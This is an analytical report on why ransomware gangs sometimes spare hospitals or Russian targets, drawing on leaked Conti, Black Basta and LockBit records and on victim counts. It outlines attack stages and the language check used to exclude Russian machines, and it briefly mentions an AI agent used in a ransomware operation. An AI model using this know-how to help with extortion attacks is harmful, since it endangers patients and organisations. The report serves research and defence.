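# Self-restraint among criminal hackers and what is lost when attacks are automated

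## How a ransomware gang works and three reasons it might spare a target

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Before about 2017 it mostly locked single devices. Gangs then turned to whole organisations, which can afford larger ransoms, and many now copy a victim's data before encrypting it. An organisation with good backups can restore its files without paying, but the gang can still threaten to publish the data on its leak site, a website where it names victims to pressure them to pay.

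Some ransomware gangs have declared hospitals, schools or critical infrastructure off limits, and Russian-speaking gangs have a rule against attacking Russia and other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (the CIS exclusion). It is unclear how seriously to take these rules, or why a gang keeps them when it does. The answer depends partly on how a gang divides its work, because the person who writes a rule is often not the person who carries out the attack.

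### Who does what

In the most common arrangement, ransomware-as-a-service, a group called the operator builds and runs the service and sets its rules. Other criminals, called affiliates, break into victims' systems and use the operator's ransomware on them for a share of the ransoms. Operators also give affiliates a web portal for making fresh copies of the ransomware, a chat system for talking to victims and space on the leak site, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency.

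Conti, a Russian-speaking gang, has the best-documented staff. A Ukrainian researcher leaked its internal chats in February 2022, after the gang declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) read more than 168,000 of the messages and found that the work was split into four functions. Managers hired people, paid them and approved expenses. Developers and system administrators wrote the software, tested it against antivirus products and kept the servers running. Access teams broke into victims' networks, and negotiators then dealt with the victims. One manager, who went by "mango", listed 81 people on his teams, with a monthly wage bill of about $146,000.

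Some of these people did not know they worked for criminals. Conti's recruiters advertised on ordinary Russian job sites and described the work as penetration testing, which means legally breaking into a client's network to find its weak spots. Employees wondered aloud why they were paid in cryptocurrency and why nobody would tell them the company's name. A programmer who does not know he is helping with an attack cannot decide to refuse.

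### One attack from start to finish

Black Basta, a ransomware-as-a-service gang that appeared in 2022, also had its chats leaked, and KELA's *Black Basta Leak* (2025) uses them to trace an attack on ZircoDATA, an Australian company that held records for other organisations. On January 24, 2024, a seller on the crime forum Exploit auctioned remote access to the company's network. Bidding opened at $1,500 and the access sold the same day. On February 5, Black Basta members shared ZircoDATA passwords and a link to its profile on ZoomInfo, a commercial business directory. They gave the same number of computers as the seller, about 663, so KELA suspects the gang bought the access. Six hours later a member reposted the message with the word "DONE".

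By February 8 the gang was discussing the blog post it would use to threaten the company, a sign that the theft and encryption were over. The gang listed ZircoDATA on its leak site on February 22, probably after negotiations failed, and boasted of 395 gigabytes of stolen archives. This was faster than usual. The gang took about 75 days on average to go from first mentioning a victim's ZoomInfo profile in its chats to listing the victim on the site.

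An affiliate's actions inside the network are best documented for LockBit, a larger gang whose management database leaked in 2025. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. The intruder enters through an exposed remote-access service or with a stolen password, then harvests more passwords to gain wider rights. The intruder next switches off antivirus software and deletes the backup copies that Windows keeps. After mapping the file shares and spreading to other machines, the intruder copies selected data to cloud storage. The encryption program runs last and leaves a ransom note. Many organisations first learn of the attack at this step, so a criminal who stops earlier usually leaves no public trace of having stopped.

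The demand depends on what the gang thinks the victim can pay. Krebs on Security (2022) reported from the leaked chats that Conti often asked for a percentage of annual revenue, and that its staff wanted subscriptions to business directories to look up earnings and insurance cover. In one case, a ransom-recovery negotiator who was friendly with the gang told it that a victim's board would pay at most $1 million. He then suggested that the gang search the stolen documents for insurance policies and bank statements so that he could bargain for more. LockBit's affiliates also used this kind of information, quoting victims' insurance contracts and bank balances back to them.

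If the victim pays, it should receive a decryptor, the program or key that restores the files, and the criminals divide the money. Castaño and colleagues followed payments through 19 Bitcoin addresses from LockBit's negotiations. In 16 of them, between 19 and 20% went to an address in the operator's own records, and the rest probably went to the affiliate. Accounts of Conti conflict. Gray and colleagues found 17 payment addresses where the money split at once into two exact shares, with Conti most often keeping 20%. Phipps and Nurse (2026), in *Inside ransomware groups*, write that Conti paid affiliates a set wage, while NCSC describes salaries topped up with commission and a core group that kept most of the profit. The difference matters for restraint because someone who keeps 80% of a ransom gives up much more by sparing a victim than someone on a flat wage does.

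### Where a person can hold back

Criminals usually choose their victims with little advance planning. Most scan the internet for unpatched devices or buy stolen passwords in bulk, and sort the results later. According to Krebs on Security, Conti typically had access to tens of thousands of compromised computers at once and used lookup services to find the ones inside large corporate networks. The person choosing a victim is therefore often sorting through computers that are already compromised, and can decide not to attack a hospital found among them.

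Criminals can also spare a target when access to its network is being sold. Initial access brokers, who resell ways into networks, test the access, count the machines and identify the company to set a price. A broker can decline to sell access to a hospital, and an affiliate can decline to bid on it.

The affiliate can stop an attack before encryption starts, and in some gangs the operator can too. The NCSC reports that some operators check the victim before they hand over the ransomware. Others apply their rules afterwards, by refusing to supply the affiliate again. The operator often steps in only once the affiliate is inside the network, and it has little control over the affiliate. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) describes how affiliates may move freely between groups for better commission or software. One victim in the LockBit chats had been hacked under the name of a rival gang, RansomHub,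 and was puzzled to find itself negotiating with LockBit. The affiliate had changed gangs and brought the victim's data along. An operator that turns down a target may therefore be sending it to a competitor.

After the damage is done, whoever sets the ransom can still ask for less, and whoever holds the decryption key can still give it away. In two cases with a Russian or Russian-speaking victim, LockBit's affiliates referred the matter to the gang's boss, who offered a free decryptor and blamed the attack on an infiltrator. In one of these cases, he said somebody had altered the key by hand to prevent decryption, and the victims complained that the decryptor did not work.

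### Restraint and incapacity

Restraint means not attacking a target, or undoing an attack, when the attacker could have gone ahead. Black Basta's members shared the ZoomInfo profiles of at least 368 companies, and KELA later confirmed breaches at roughly 42 of them. The gang did not necessarily spare the rest. A password may have failed, or the affiliate may have turned to other work. Some of the companies may even have been breached and paid, since victims who pay do not appear on leak sites.

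Organisations probably escape attack more often because gangs are short of staff than because gangs are short of victims. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank, argues that access to victims does not limit the ransomware business. When the gang Cl0p used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to take data relating to over a thousand victims at once, it showed signs of struggling to handle so many. A gang with more victims than it can handle will leave many organisations alone even if it has no scruples about attacking them, so the fact that a hospital was not attacked is poor evidence of restraint.

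According to the NCSC, criminals use whichever approach seems most likely to bring payment. They tend to encrypt the systems of logistics companies, which cannot work without their data, but prefer to steal data without encrypting it when they attack healthcare services, where patient privacy matters most. A hospital whose computers keep running may therefore look as if the gang spared it, even if the gang has stolen its data.

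To spare a target, the attacker also has to know what it is. The archives stolen from ZircoDATA, which was not a hospital, included 4,000 documents from Monash Medical Centre, among them records from family violence and sexual support clinics. A gang with a sincere rule against harming patients could have broken it in that attack without noticing.

### Three explanations

The moral explanation is that attackers hold back because they think the harm would be wrong. Neutralisation theory makes this more plausible. Criminologists have argued since the 1950s that many offenders share ordinary norms and have to talk themselves out of guilt before or after a crime. Connolly, Arief and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Neutralisation Theory to Better Understand Ransomware Offenders*, looked for such excuses in nine published documents based on interviews with alleged ransomware criminals. They found,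 among others, denial of injury (nobody really got hurt) and the claim that other people do worse. In the finished study, *Ransomware crime through the lens of neutralisation theory*, Connolly, Borrion and Arief (2025) found that eight of the nine interviewees negated society's norms and eight blamed circumstances.

The finding gives the moral explanation some support, since people with no conscience would hardly need excuses. It also shows how a good enough excuse can overcome conscience. Sparing hospitals may even serve as the excuse for attacking everyone else. The interviewees were also talking to journalists and security companies, so they might have wanted to look better than they are.

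The deterrence explanation is that attackers spare some targets because they fear arrest, disruption or retaliation. The British agencies explain operators' target rules this way, describing them as a "risk-driven approach" to the attention of law enforcement. They can point to the DarkSide gang, whose brand collapsed soon after it attacked the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021. But their job includes deterring criminals, so they could be expected to favour this explanation.

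According to the commercial explanation, attackers hold back when an attack would be unprofitable or harm the business. Phipps and Nurse reviewed 551 sources on Conti, LockBit and BlackCat and conclude that all three gangs put earnings above everything else, since each hit healthcare or critical infrastructure while claiming to restrict such attacks. Putting earnings first need not mean attacking everyone. A victim pays only if it believes it will receive the decryption key, so a reputation for keeping promises is worth money, and Conti's negotiators told victims that the gang kept its word. But the profit motive can also make a hospital an attractive target. Black Basta prioritised high-revenue targets with known weaknesses and focused on finance, health and law, according to *Inside Black Basta Chat Logs Expose Ransomware Operations* (2025), a bulletin from H-ISAC, the health sector's threat-sharing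 body.

The explanations predict different behaviour in four situations.

| | Moral | Deterrence | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does restraint hold in private? | Yes, and members object to the harm itself | Yes, but members talk about police and attention | Only where it pays, and members talk about money and reputation |
| What happens under police pressure? | Little changes | It grows, as long as holding back buys safety | It follows the effect on income, and may collapse if the gang needs to win back affiliates |
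| Does it vanish when the target pays well? | No | Not unless the ransom outweighs the danger | Yes |
| Does it cover obscure victims? | Yes, as much as famous ones | Mostly not, since few people would notice | Only if they are poor or troublesome to extort |

Police pressure is the hardest of these to interpret. A gang that fears the police should become more careful as they close in. But once the police have seized its servers, the gang may decide that its restraint brought no benefit and drop its rules. If a gang abandons restraint after a raid, that is therefore clearer evidence against the moral explanation than against deterrence.

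Motives can also mix, and a single act can fit all three explanations. LockBit's offer of free decryptors to Russian victims could equally come from reluctance to hurt compatriots, fear of the Russian police, or a calculation that the gang would lose its business if it lost its safe home. British police think it highly likely that most Russian-language gangs with links to the state are only tolerated by it, and the state can withdraw that tolerance. People in the same gang may have different motives. The affiliate may feel uneasy about attacking a clinic while the operator worries about the FBI.

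Software already does much of the work in an attack, including spreading between machines and encrypting data. Some of it can also apply rules without supervision. LockBit's ransomware, for example, can check a computer's language settings, a kind of test that gangs can use to keep their programs off Russian machines. An operator moved by fear or profit could write more such exclusions into software in advance. Unease about a particular victim is harder to write in beforehand, because somebody has to see who the victim is. According to RUSI, a human still directed the choice of targets and oversaw every stage of JADEPUFFER, a recent ransomware operation that used an AI agent (an AI model that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one). It is unclear which decisions, from picking the victim to releasing the key, people will still make as agents take over more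 of the work.

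## Public promises to spare hospitals, checked against victim counts

### The pandemic pledges of March 2020

In March 2020, Lawrence Abrams of the security news site BleepingComputer asked several ransomware gangs whether they would keep attacking health and medical organisations during the COVID-19 outbreak. The gangs included Maze, DoppelPaymer, Ryuk, REvil (also called Sodinokibi), PwndLocker and Ako. DoppelPaymer answered first, and Maze followed with what it called a press release. Later that month the site added answers from Netwalker, Clop and Nefilim. TechTarget's *Maze ransomware gang pledges to stop attacking hospitals* reports that Ryuk and REvil did not respond, and the article has no answer from PwndLocker or Ako either.

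Only Maze promised to change its behaviour. It said it would stop "all activity versus all kinds of medical organizations" until the virus situation stabilised, and it also offered discounts to its commercial victims. DoppelPaymer said it always tried to avoid hospitals and nursing homes. Clop claimed never to have attacked hospitals, orphanages, nursing homes or charities, and Nefilim wrote that the pandemic "has not changed our stance on our targets". If these three gangs were telling the truth, their answers gave no reason to expect fewer attacks on hospitals.

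Netwalker did not promise to spare hospitals. It claimed that nobody would break into one on purpose, but when Abrams asked about hospitals encrypted by accident, it answered that the victim "must pay for the decryption".

DoppelPaymer, Clop and Nefilim all said they would decrypt a hospital's files for free if they hit one by mistake. DoppelPaymer added that it would check two or three times first, because victims had lied to it before, including a company that tried to pass as a dog shelter. DoppelPaymer offered no free decryptor to drug companies, which it accused of making extra money from the panic. Clop took a similar view of drug companies, but said it would give a free key to a laboratory that could prove it was working on a vaccine. Clop had already removed some drug companies from its leak site, possibly because they had paid.

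DoppelPaymer and Clop made arguments about who deserved to be attacked, which is a kind of moral reasoning. Their reasoning also allowed attacks on some of the richest companies in the health sector.

In January 2020 Maze had already told the blogger who writes as Dissent that it tried to avoid large medical centres that treat patients, "so as not to inadvertently cause real physical harm". *Ransomware attackers pledge to back off attacking medical entities during pandemic* (Dissent, 2020) reports that Maze also claimed to have given free decryptors to some hospices. But after its March promise Maze published data from Hammersmith Medicines Research, a company on standby to run trials of coronavirus vaccines. The gang maintained that it would not encrypt any medical organisation after March 18. That reading still allowed it to publish stolen medical files, though most people would understand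 a promise to stop "all activity" to cover publication too.

Ian Thornton-Trump, head of security at the company Cyjax, thought the gangs made these promises to protect themselves. CPO Magazine reported his argument that attacking a health organisation during a crisis would bring a disproportionate response. He may well be right, but we can't tell from the announcements. Maze's press release took little effort to send, and the gang could have sent it out of either fear of the police or pity for patients.

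### What operators told their affiliates

TechTarget pointed out that it was also unclear how much the gangs controlled who was attacked, since affiliates carry out the break-ins. An operator's rules for affiliates are therefore better evidence than its answers to a journalist.

LockBit's 2022 rules banned attacks on medical institutions where an attack could cause deaths, and named cardiology centres, neurosurgical departments and maternity hospitals. They allowed attacks on drug companies and dentists, according to HIPAA Journal, a US publication on medical privacy. Sophos' *LockBit in action* describes a narrower ban, on encrypting organisations that deliver acute care.

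KillSec, a smaller service, has nearly the same rule as LockBit. Its undated terms, which RansomLook's *killsec3 — RaaS Rules* reproduces, forbid encryption where losing files could kill people and give the same three examples. KillSec probably copied them. A new operator can copy a competitor's rules along with the rest of its business model, so finding the rule on a website is weak evidence that anyone there thought about patients.

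The KillSec terms allow affiliates to steal data from any medical facility because "this data is often highly sensitive". That sensitivity makes the data more useful for extortion, but it also makes the theft more harmful to patients. *Ransomware in Healthcare* (Bell, 2026) describes how a gang called Devman released HIV test results with patients' names and ages, and threatened to publish a live map of where HIV-positive patients lived.

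Even so, a ban on encryption alone gives patients some protection, because a hospital can still treat people using records that have been stolen but not encrypted. The ban covers the harm most likely to kill patients, as the moral explanation predicts. But deaths would also bring the most police attention, so the deterrence explanation predicts the same rule.

LockBit did little to enforce its version of the promise to spare hospitals. Sophos found that the operators exercised little oversight over which victims affiliates chose, which helped the service grow to dozens of affiliates. LockBit apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in Toronto in December 2022. But affiliates later attacked a German hospital group, Katholische Hospitalvereinigung Ostwestfalen, and two hospitals in upstate New York, according to TechRadar's *LockBit ransomware hits another US healthcare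 firm, threatens to leak customer data*.

LockBit gave up the rule in the second half of 2025. Bell reports that under LockBit 5.0, affiliates are "allowed to attack any medical facilities". Montini's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware* adds that the new terms make affiliates legally responsible. Bell's counts do not suggest that the rule had prevented many attacks. LockBit listed four hospitals on its leak site in 2023, twelve in 2024 and four in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to interpret because the gang was weaker by then, but the twelve hospitals in 2024 were listed while the rule still applied.

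### An affiliate who deplored attacks on hospitals

In September 2020 researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, began interviewing a LockBit criminal whom they call Aleks. He asked them to describe him as a "LockBit operator", but he worked alone and used LockBit's ransomware, so he was an affiliate. *Interview with a LockBit ransomware operator* (Khodjibaev, Korzhevin and McKay, 2021) places him in Siberia and in his early thirties. He had worked in IT, felt that nobody in Russia appreciated his skills, and said he wanted to teach companies a lesson about security.

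Aleks claimed to avoid healthcare, education and labour unions. He said that being a criminal did not mean "you have to stop being a human being", and he used an expletive for people who attacked hospitals during the pandemic. He also said that 80 to 90% of attacked hospitals pay because they "simply have no choice".

The researchers suspected that he attacked hospitals himself. They reasoned that presumably only someone involved in such attacks would know how often hospitals pay, and that his denial was so passionate that he might be hiding something. The first point is reasonable, though he could have heard the figure from other criminals. The second is weak, because an honest man who was angry about the subject could deny it just as passionately.

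Talos could not confirm the payment figure either. If it is even roughly right, though, an affiliate who spares hospitals gives up some of his most reliable income, and a purely commercial attacker would seek hospitals out. Some gangs do. Bell reports that in 2025 a gang called Nova advertised on a crime forum for access to an American or European healthcare company with revenue of at least $500 million. HHS's *LockBit ransomware*, a US health department briefing that draws on interviews by the YouTube channel Russian OSINT, lists among its takeaways that the pandemic had been a boon.

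### Attacks before and after the pledges

The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future counted publicly reported ransomware attacks on US healthcare providers in the first five months of 2019 and 2020.

| Year | January | February | March | April | May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 2020 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 25 |

Recorded Future's *Continued Rise in Ransomware Attacks Against Healthcare Providers* (2020) gives the 2020 total as 26, although its monthly figures add up to 25. It concludes that the criminals' pledge to spare hospitals "was a lie".

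Maze made its promise on March 18, so this comparison leaves out March. The number of attacks rose by a third, from nine in January and February 2020 (4.5 a month) to twelve in April and May (6 a month).

However, attacks rose by three in 2019 as well, from five to eight between the same months, when there was no pandemic and no pledge. Chance alone could also easily produce such an increase. If attacks arrived at random and at a steady rate, twelve or more of 21 attacks over the four months would fall in April and May about one time in three.

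The figures also combine gangs that had promised to spare hospitals with gangs that had not. Recorded Future attributed six confirmed attacks to Maze and four to Netwalker, the two gangs that seemed most focused on healthcare, but Netwalker had made no such promise. The dates of Maze's attacks are not given. Even if all six fell between January and May 2020, they would average little more than one a month. Maze could have stopped these attacks completely on March 18 and the drop in the total would have been too small to notice, especially if another gang attacked slightly more often.

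Slow reporting probably hides some of the rise. US healthcare providers must report a breach that exposes the data of more than 500 patients, but the reports can appear months later, and Recorded Future was already writing about April and May in June.

The counts show that there was no general ceasefire, but no gangs had jointly promised one. Recorded Future gives no figures for DoppelPaymer, Clop or Nefilim, so "a lie" is too strong a verdict on them. The Hammersmith leak is better evidence against Maze than the counts are.

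### How many hospitals, and how many deaths

A longer series avoids the problem of small monthly numbers. In *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care*, Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022) found 374 ransomware attacks on US healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021. The annual number more than doubled over the period, and the attacks exposed nearly 42 million patients' personal health information. Attackers also became more likely to hit large organisations with several facilities.

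These figures cover clinics as well as hospitals, but they leave out health insurers and the companies that process medical claims. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) gives the example of a February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which compromised the health information of 100 million people and disrupted care across the United States. An affiliate could obey a rule against attacking hospitals and still seriously harm them by attacking a company like this.

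McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues (2023) found in *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* that attackers hit 163 of 4,531 US acute care hospitals (3.6%) between 2016 and 2021. These hospitals had higher revenue than the others. This fits the commercial explanation, but hospitals with more revenue also tend to have more computers and staff, which give attackers more ways in.

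Some of these attacks killed people. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched attacks on hospitals to claims data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals with poor security may differ from other hospitals in ways that also affect patients, so the study compared each attacked hospital with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later (see its appendix). Ransomware eventually hit the hospitals in both groups, and they differ mainly in when it did.

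Hospitals treated 17 to 24% fewer patients in the first week of a ransomware attack, and numbers recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). About three in every 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, compared with about four in 100 during an attack. SecureWorld (2024) reported that an earlier version of the research estimated a total of 42 to 67 deaths from the attacks between 2016 and 2021.

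The real toll is probably higher, because the estimate covers only Medicare patients and an attack also affects people whom ambulances take to other hospitals instead. The review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* summarises a study by Pham and colleagues of cardiac arrests that happened outside hospital and were treated at facilities near an attacked one. The share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there are probably few such patients during a single attack.

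These findings make the gangs' rules look poorly designed for saving lives. LockBit and KillSec named heart, brain and maternity care as the places where encryption could kill. But Neprash and colleagues measured deaths across all conditions and found the increase among hospital patients in general. An affiliate who avoided specialist heart centres but encrypted an ordinary general hospital could still put patients' lives at risk.

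### Counts for 2025 and 2026

By October 3, 2025, healthcare organisations had reported 364 hacking incidents to the US health department that year, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). The figure includes break-ins that did not involve ransomware.

Bell classified 1,592 healthcare listings on 135 leak sites between January 2023 and December 2025. Annual listings rose by 86% over the period, with hospital listings up 51% and clinic listings up 157%. The hospital figures are slightly inconsistent, since Bell also reports a 9% fall in 2024 and a 74% rise in 2025, which together would make a rise of about 58%.

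Flare's *Ransomware-as-a-Service* (2026) reports 2,122 leak-site victims in the first quarter of 2026, the second-highest first-quarter total on record. That total covers every sector, with no separate figure for healthcare.

Leak sites are a poor guide to how many organisations criminals attack. In *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak*, Trellix found 103 organisations in the gang's private records that had negotiated with its affiliates between December 2024 and April 2025. By May 9, only 12 of them had appeared on LockBit's leak site and one more on RansomHub's, though some of the other 90 may have been listed later.

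Hospitals may be missing from leak sites more often than other victims, which would skew comparisons between them. Trellix confirmed 18 payments among the 103 victims, or about 17%. If Aleks was right that 80 to 90% of hospitals pay, and if victims who pay stay off the site, then criminals attacked between five and ten hospitals for each one listed. A gang that publicly forbids attacks on hospitals also has a reason not to list any it attacked.

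Other errors inflate the numbers. Bell counts a victim twice if two gangs list it. Gangs sometimes name a hospital when they have only broken into one of its suppliers, or confuse it with a similarly named organisation. The count can also be too low, because some gangs have no leak site.

### The missing comparison

Even a perfect count would not measure restraint, because we would also need to know how many hospitals gangs would have attacked if they had no scruples or fears about it. Between 2016 and 2021 they hit 163 US hospitals. Restraint prevented about half the attacks if unrestrained criminals would have hit 330, but none if they would have hit 163 anyway. A rising total also doesn't show how much restraint has weakened, since the number of attackers may have grown too.

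Comparing gangs is slightly more informative. Bell found that in 2025 healthcare organisations made up over 18% of the victims listed by INC Ransom and just over 10% of those listed by Qilin. They made up about 3% of the almost 1,200 victims listed by Akira and Clop together, or roughly 36. At Qilin's rate, Akira and Clop would have listed about 120. The difference of about 80 is a rough guess at how many healthcare organisations restraint could have spared, and it assumes that all these gangs had similar victims to choose from.

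That assumption is doubtful for Clop, which often takes data from everyone who uses one flawed program, as it did with MOVEit. Flare attributes about 390 of Clop's victims in early 2025 to a flaw in software from the company Cleo. If few hospitals used that software, Clop would have had few hospitals to attack.

Clop's record fits its 2020 statement in one respect. The statement left commercial drug companies off the list of protected organisations, and in 2023 Clop listed seven of them on its leak site, the second-highest number of any gang. It was not among the top three gangs by number of hospital victims in any year from 2023 to 2025.

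Akira is a better candidate for restraint. It listed 22 healthcare organisations as victims in 2025, and about 82% of them did not care for patients directly. Bell thinks this suggests deliberate avoidance, but notes that the way Akira finds or buys access could also explain it. If the gang is holding back, it may want to avoid killing anyone, or it may want to avoid the attention from the press and the police that deaths would bring.

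### The rule against attacking Russia

The CIS exclusion has lasted better than the rules protecting hospitals, which some services have dropped or rejected while keeping the exclusion. Qilin excluded CIS countries when it recruited affiliates in October 2023, according to HC3's *Qilin, aka Agenda Ransomware* (2024), a profile from the US health department's cybersecurity centre. In 2024, Qilin announced on its leak site that it would attack medical institutions.

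| Service | Hospitals | Russia and neighbouring countries |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, 2022 | No attacks where deaths could follow | Off limits |
| LockBit 5.0, from 2025 | Any medical facility allowed | Off limits |
| KillSec, undated | No encryption where deaths could follow, but data theft allowed | Off limits |
| Qilin, 2023–2024 | Announced attacks on medical institutions | Off limits |

New services also copy the exclusion. Flare reports that The Gentlemen, a gang that offers affiliates 90% of each ransom, tells them that work in Russia and CIS countries "is strictly prohibited". Its victim count rose from 40 in the last quarter of 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026.

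Some ransomware enforces the exclusion with a language check that runs before any encryption. The program compares the computer's language settings with a list in its code and shuts down if it finds a match. HC3's *LockBit 3.0 Ransomware* (2022) lists languages that version checks for.

The check is crude because it tests a computer's language rather than its location. Ransomware could encrypt a Russian company's servers if they run in English, while it might spare a Russian speaker's laptop in Berlin. The check also runs late in the attack, usually after the intruder has copied the data. But it doesn't depend on the affiliate's judgement. A similar check for hospitals would be much harder to write, because no standard computer setting identifies the owner as a hospital.

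Affiliates sometimes attack Russian targets despite the exclusion. In February 2025, two affiliates encrypted the systems of two Russian government bodies, Moscow's bridge-building department and the municipality of Chebarkul. Any checks in LockBit's software failed to stop either attack. LockBit offered both victims free decryptors. It also apologised, suspended the affiliate it held responsible and labelled the account "ru target", according to Dataconomy's *LockBit 4.0 panel breach shows internal disorder* (2025).

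Two Russian victims are few compared with the 103 victims that negotiated with LockBit in those months. But this doesn't prove that the exclusion prevented many attacks because, as with the hospital figures, there is no figure for how many would have happened without the rule. Aleks told Talos that organisations in post-Soviet countries are not lucrative enough to be worth his time, so some affiliates might leave them alone even without a rule.

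Low profits cannot be the only reason for the exclusion. Russia has rich companies too, and the services also forbid attacks on them. KillSec, by contrast, allows attacks on drug companies, dental clinics and plastic surgery centres as long as they are private and profitable. The exclusion also protects obscure victims. Few people outside Russia would have noticed an attack on Chebarkul, but LockBit still tried to undo it.

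Fear of the Russian state explains this well. Many of these criminals live in or near Russia, where the police can reach them. When the decryptor failed, Chebarkul's officials threatened to contact the federal authorities, a threat that would carry less weight coming from a hospital in New York. Talos suspected that Aleks, who spoke of patriotism, was protecting himself from retaliation.

Aleks also said he would spare "friends of Russia" such as China, but loyalty to Russia's allies had little if any influence on LockBit's affiliates. Trellix found that they attacked China more than any other country between December 2024 and April 2025.

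Fear of Moscow does not fully explain the list of protected countries, though. KillSec also bans attacks on Ukraine, Georgia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, whose governments the Russian state has little reason to protect. KillSec says the policy "respects the origins of our core developers and partners". Some of them may have family in these countries, or live there and fear the local police. KillSec may also have copied the list from another gang, as it seems to have done with its rule about hospitals.

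## What gang members said to each other about hospitals in leaked chats

Ransomware gangs write their public rules with affiliates, victims, journalists and the police in mind. Messages between members are better evidence of why a gang spares a hospital, because a manager who privately tells a colleague to leave a clinic alone has no audience to impress. People are also less careful in private, and The Record's *Inside Conti leaks* describes the Conti gang's chats as showing hackers with their guards down.

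Private messages can still mislead. Members want to please the boss or talk a colleague into extra work, so it matters who each message was for.

### Who leaked the chats, and what is missing from them

On February 25, 2022, Conti posted a statement supporting the Russian government, then softened it within hours. Two days later, a Ukrainian researcher began leaking the gang's files through a Twitter account called ContiLeaks. Gray and colleagues read about 168,000 messages from the gang's server for Jabber, an instant-messaging system, and the leak included another 88,110 from a second chat server. In the leak's first days, Rapid7 (2022) suspected that the leaker was a very senior gang member or a group of disgruntled affiliates.

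On February 11, 2025, three years after Conti's chats leaked, someone using the name ExploitWhispers published almost 200,000 of the Black Basta gang's messages from September 2023 to September 2024. BushidoToken's *BlackBasta Leaks* (2025) describes the gang as made up of former Conti members. The leaker complained that Black Basta had attacked Russian banks, but Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* found no evidence of such attacks in the messages. However, the messages end more than four months before the leak, so they would not show a later attack.

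The identity of ExploitWhispers is unknown. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that the leaker was probably a member of the gang, since an outsider would have had to hack the chat server or trick someone into giving them access. The Record's *Black Basta is latest ransomware group to be hit by leak* leaves open the possibility that the leak was a covert police operation.

A leaker with a grudge could leave out or alter messages. In Conti's case, Bitcoin addresses in the chats match addresses that researchers had already linked to its ransoms, so wholesale forgery is very unlikely. But the logs are incomplete. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) describes missing messages, encrypted messages and Russian slang that automatic translation turns into nonsense. According to Gray and colleagues, the gaps coincide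 with times when law enforcement disrupted the gang. The record is thinnest when members had most reason to fear the police. Black Basta's leaders also discussed some matters in person at an office.

Tone is another difficulty. SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group's Inner Workings* warns that sincere and sarcastic remarks in the Black Basta chats can be hard to tell apart. Some members also suspected each other. Tinker, who negotiated with Black Basta's victims, said a former boss at Conti had lost touch with him because the boss thought he worked for the FSB, Russia's security service. Members who think a colleague may be an informer have good reason to sound harmless in writing.

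### Conti's ban on healthcare and the attacks of October 2020

At least one Conti manager told a colleague that healthcare was off limits. Gray and colleagues describe an exchange between reshaev, who managed the building of the ransomware, and pin, possibly an affiliate. Pin defended targeting a sports treatment centre, saying it had insurance and no resuscitation unit. Reshaev replied that the gang had a policy against ransoming healthcare and advised pin to avoid such targets.

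Neither man was talking to the public, so the exchange is good evidence that some people in the gang took the rule seriously. The reason for the rule is less clear, since reshaev only cited the policy. Pin's defence is more informative because he argued both that the centre would pay and that nobody there needed resuscitating. He presumably expected reshaev to care whether the attack could kill someone. Reshaev may have cared for the patients' sake or because deaths would bring the police.

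The insurance figure also illustrates the translation problem. Gray and colleagues give it as "over 3K", but a gang that demanded millions would hardly have been interested in a $3,000 policy, so the original may have meant a much larger sum.

Target, the manager who ran Conti's hacking teams, had no reservations about attacking hospitals. In the autumn of 2020, during the pandemic, he cursed "the clinics in the USA this week" in a message to another hacker and added that the attack would cause panic. On the Saturday before the attacks, he ordered everyone to work. By that October, the gang had access to more than 400 healthcare facilities in the United States, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Conti's Ransomware Toll on the Healthcare Industry* (2022).

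On October 28, the FBI and other US agencies held a hastily arranged conference call to warn healthcare executives of an "imminent cybercrime threat", KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that day. Ransomware hit at least five healthcare organisations within 24 hours. An industry source told the site that about one a day was normal.

The gang infected far fewer hospitals than it could reach. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia-based cybercriminals have targeted more than 400 U.S. hospitals in cyber operations* puts the number infected at about 30 as of October 2020, with ransom demands of $5 million in some cases. Nothing in Target's messages suggests that the gang spared the others out of pity. The warning may have helped some hospitals shut the intruders out, or the gang may have had too few people to attack them all.

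Some of the attackers liked medical facilities as a source of money. The US government attributes the wave to TrickBot, a gang that shared members with Conti and whose software gave Conti a way into many networks. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *United States and United Kingdom Sanction Members of Russia-Based Trickbot Cybercrime Gang* (2023) describes an attack on three medical facilities in Minnesota that forced ambulances to divert, and says TrickBot members "publicly gloated" about how easy the facilities were to attack and how fast they paid. Axios' *U.S., U.K. sanction Russian cybercrime gang Trickbot members* (2023) reports that they gloated in internal messages. The difference matters a little, because public boasting could be advertising, while boasting to colleagues is more likely to be sincere.

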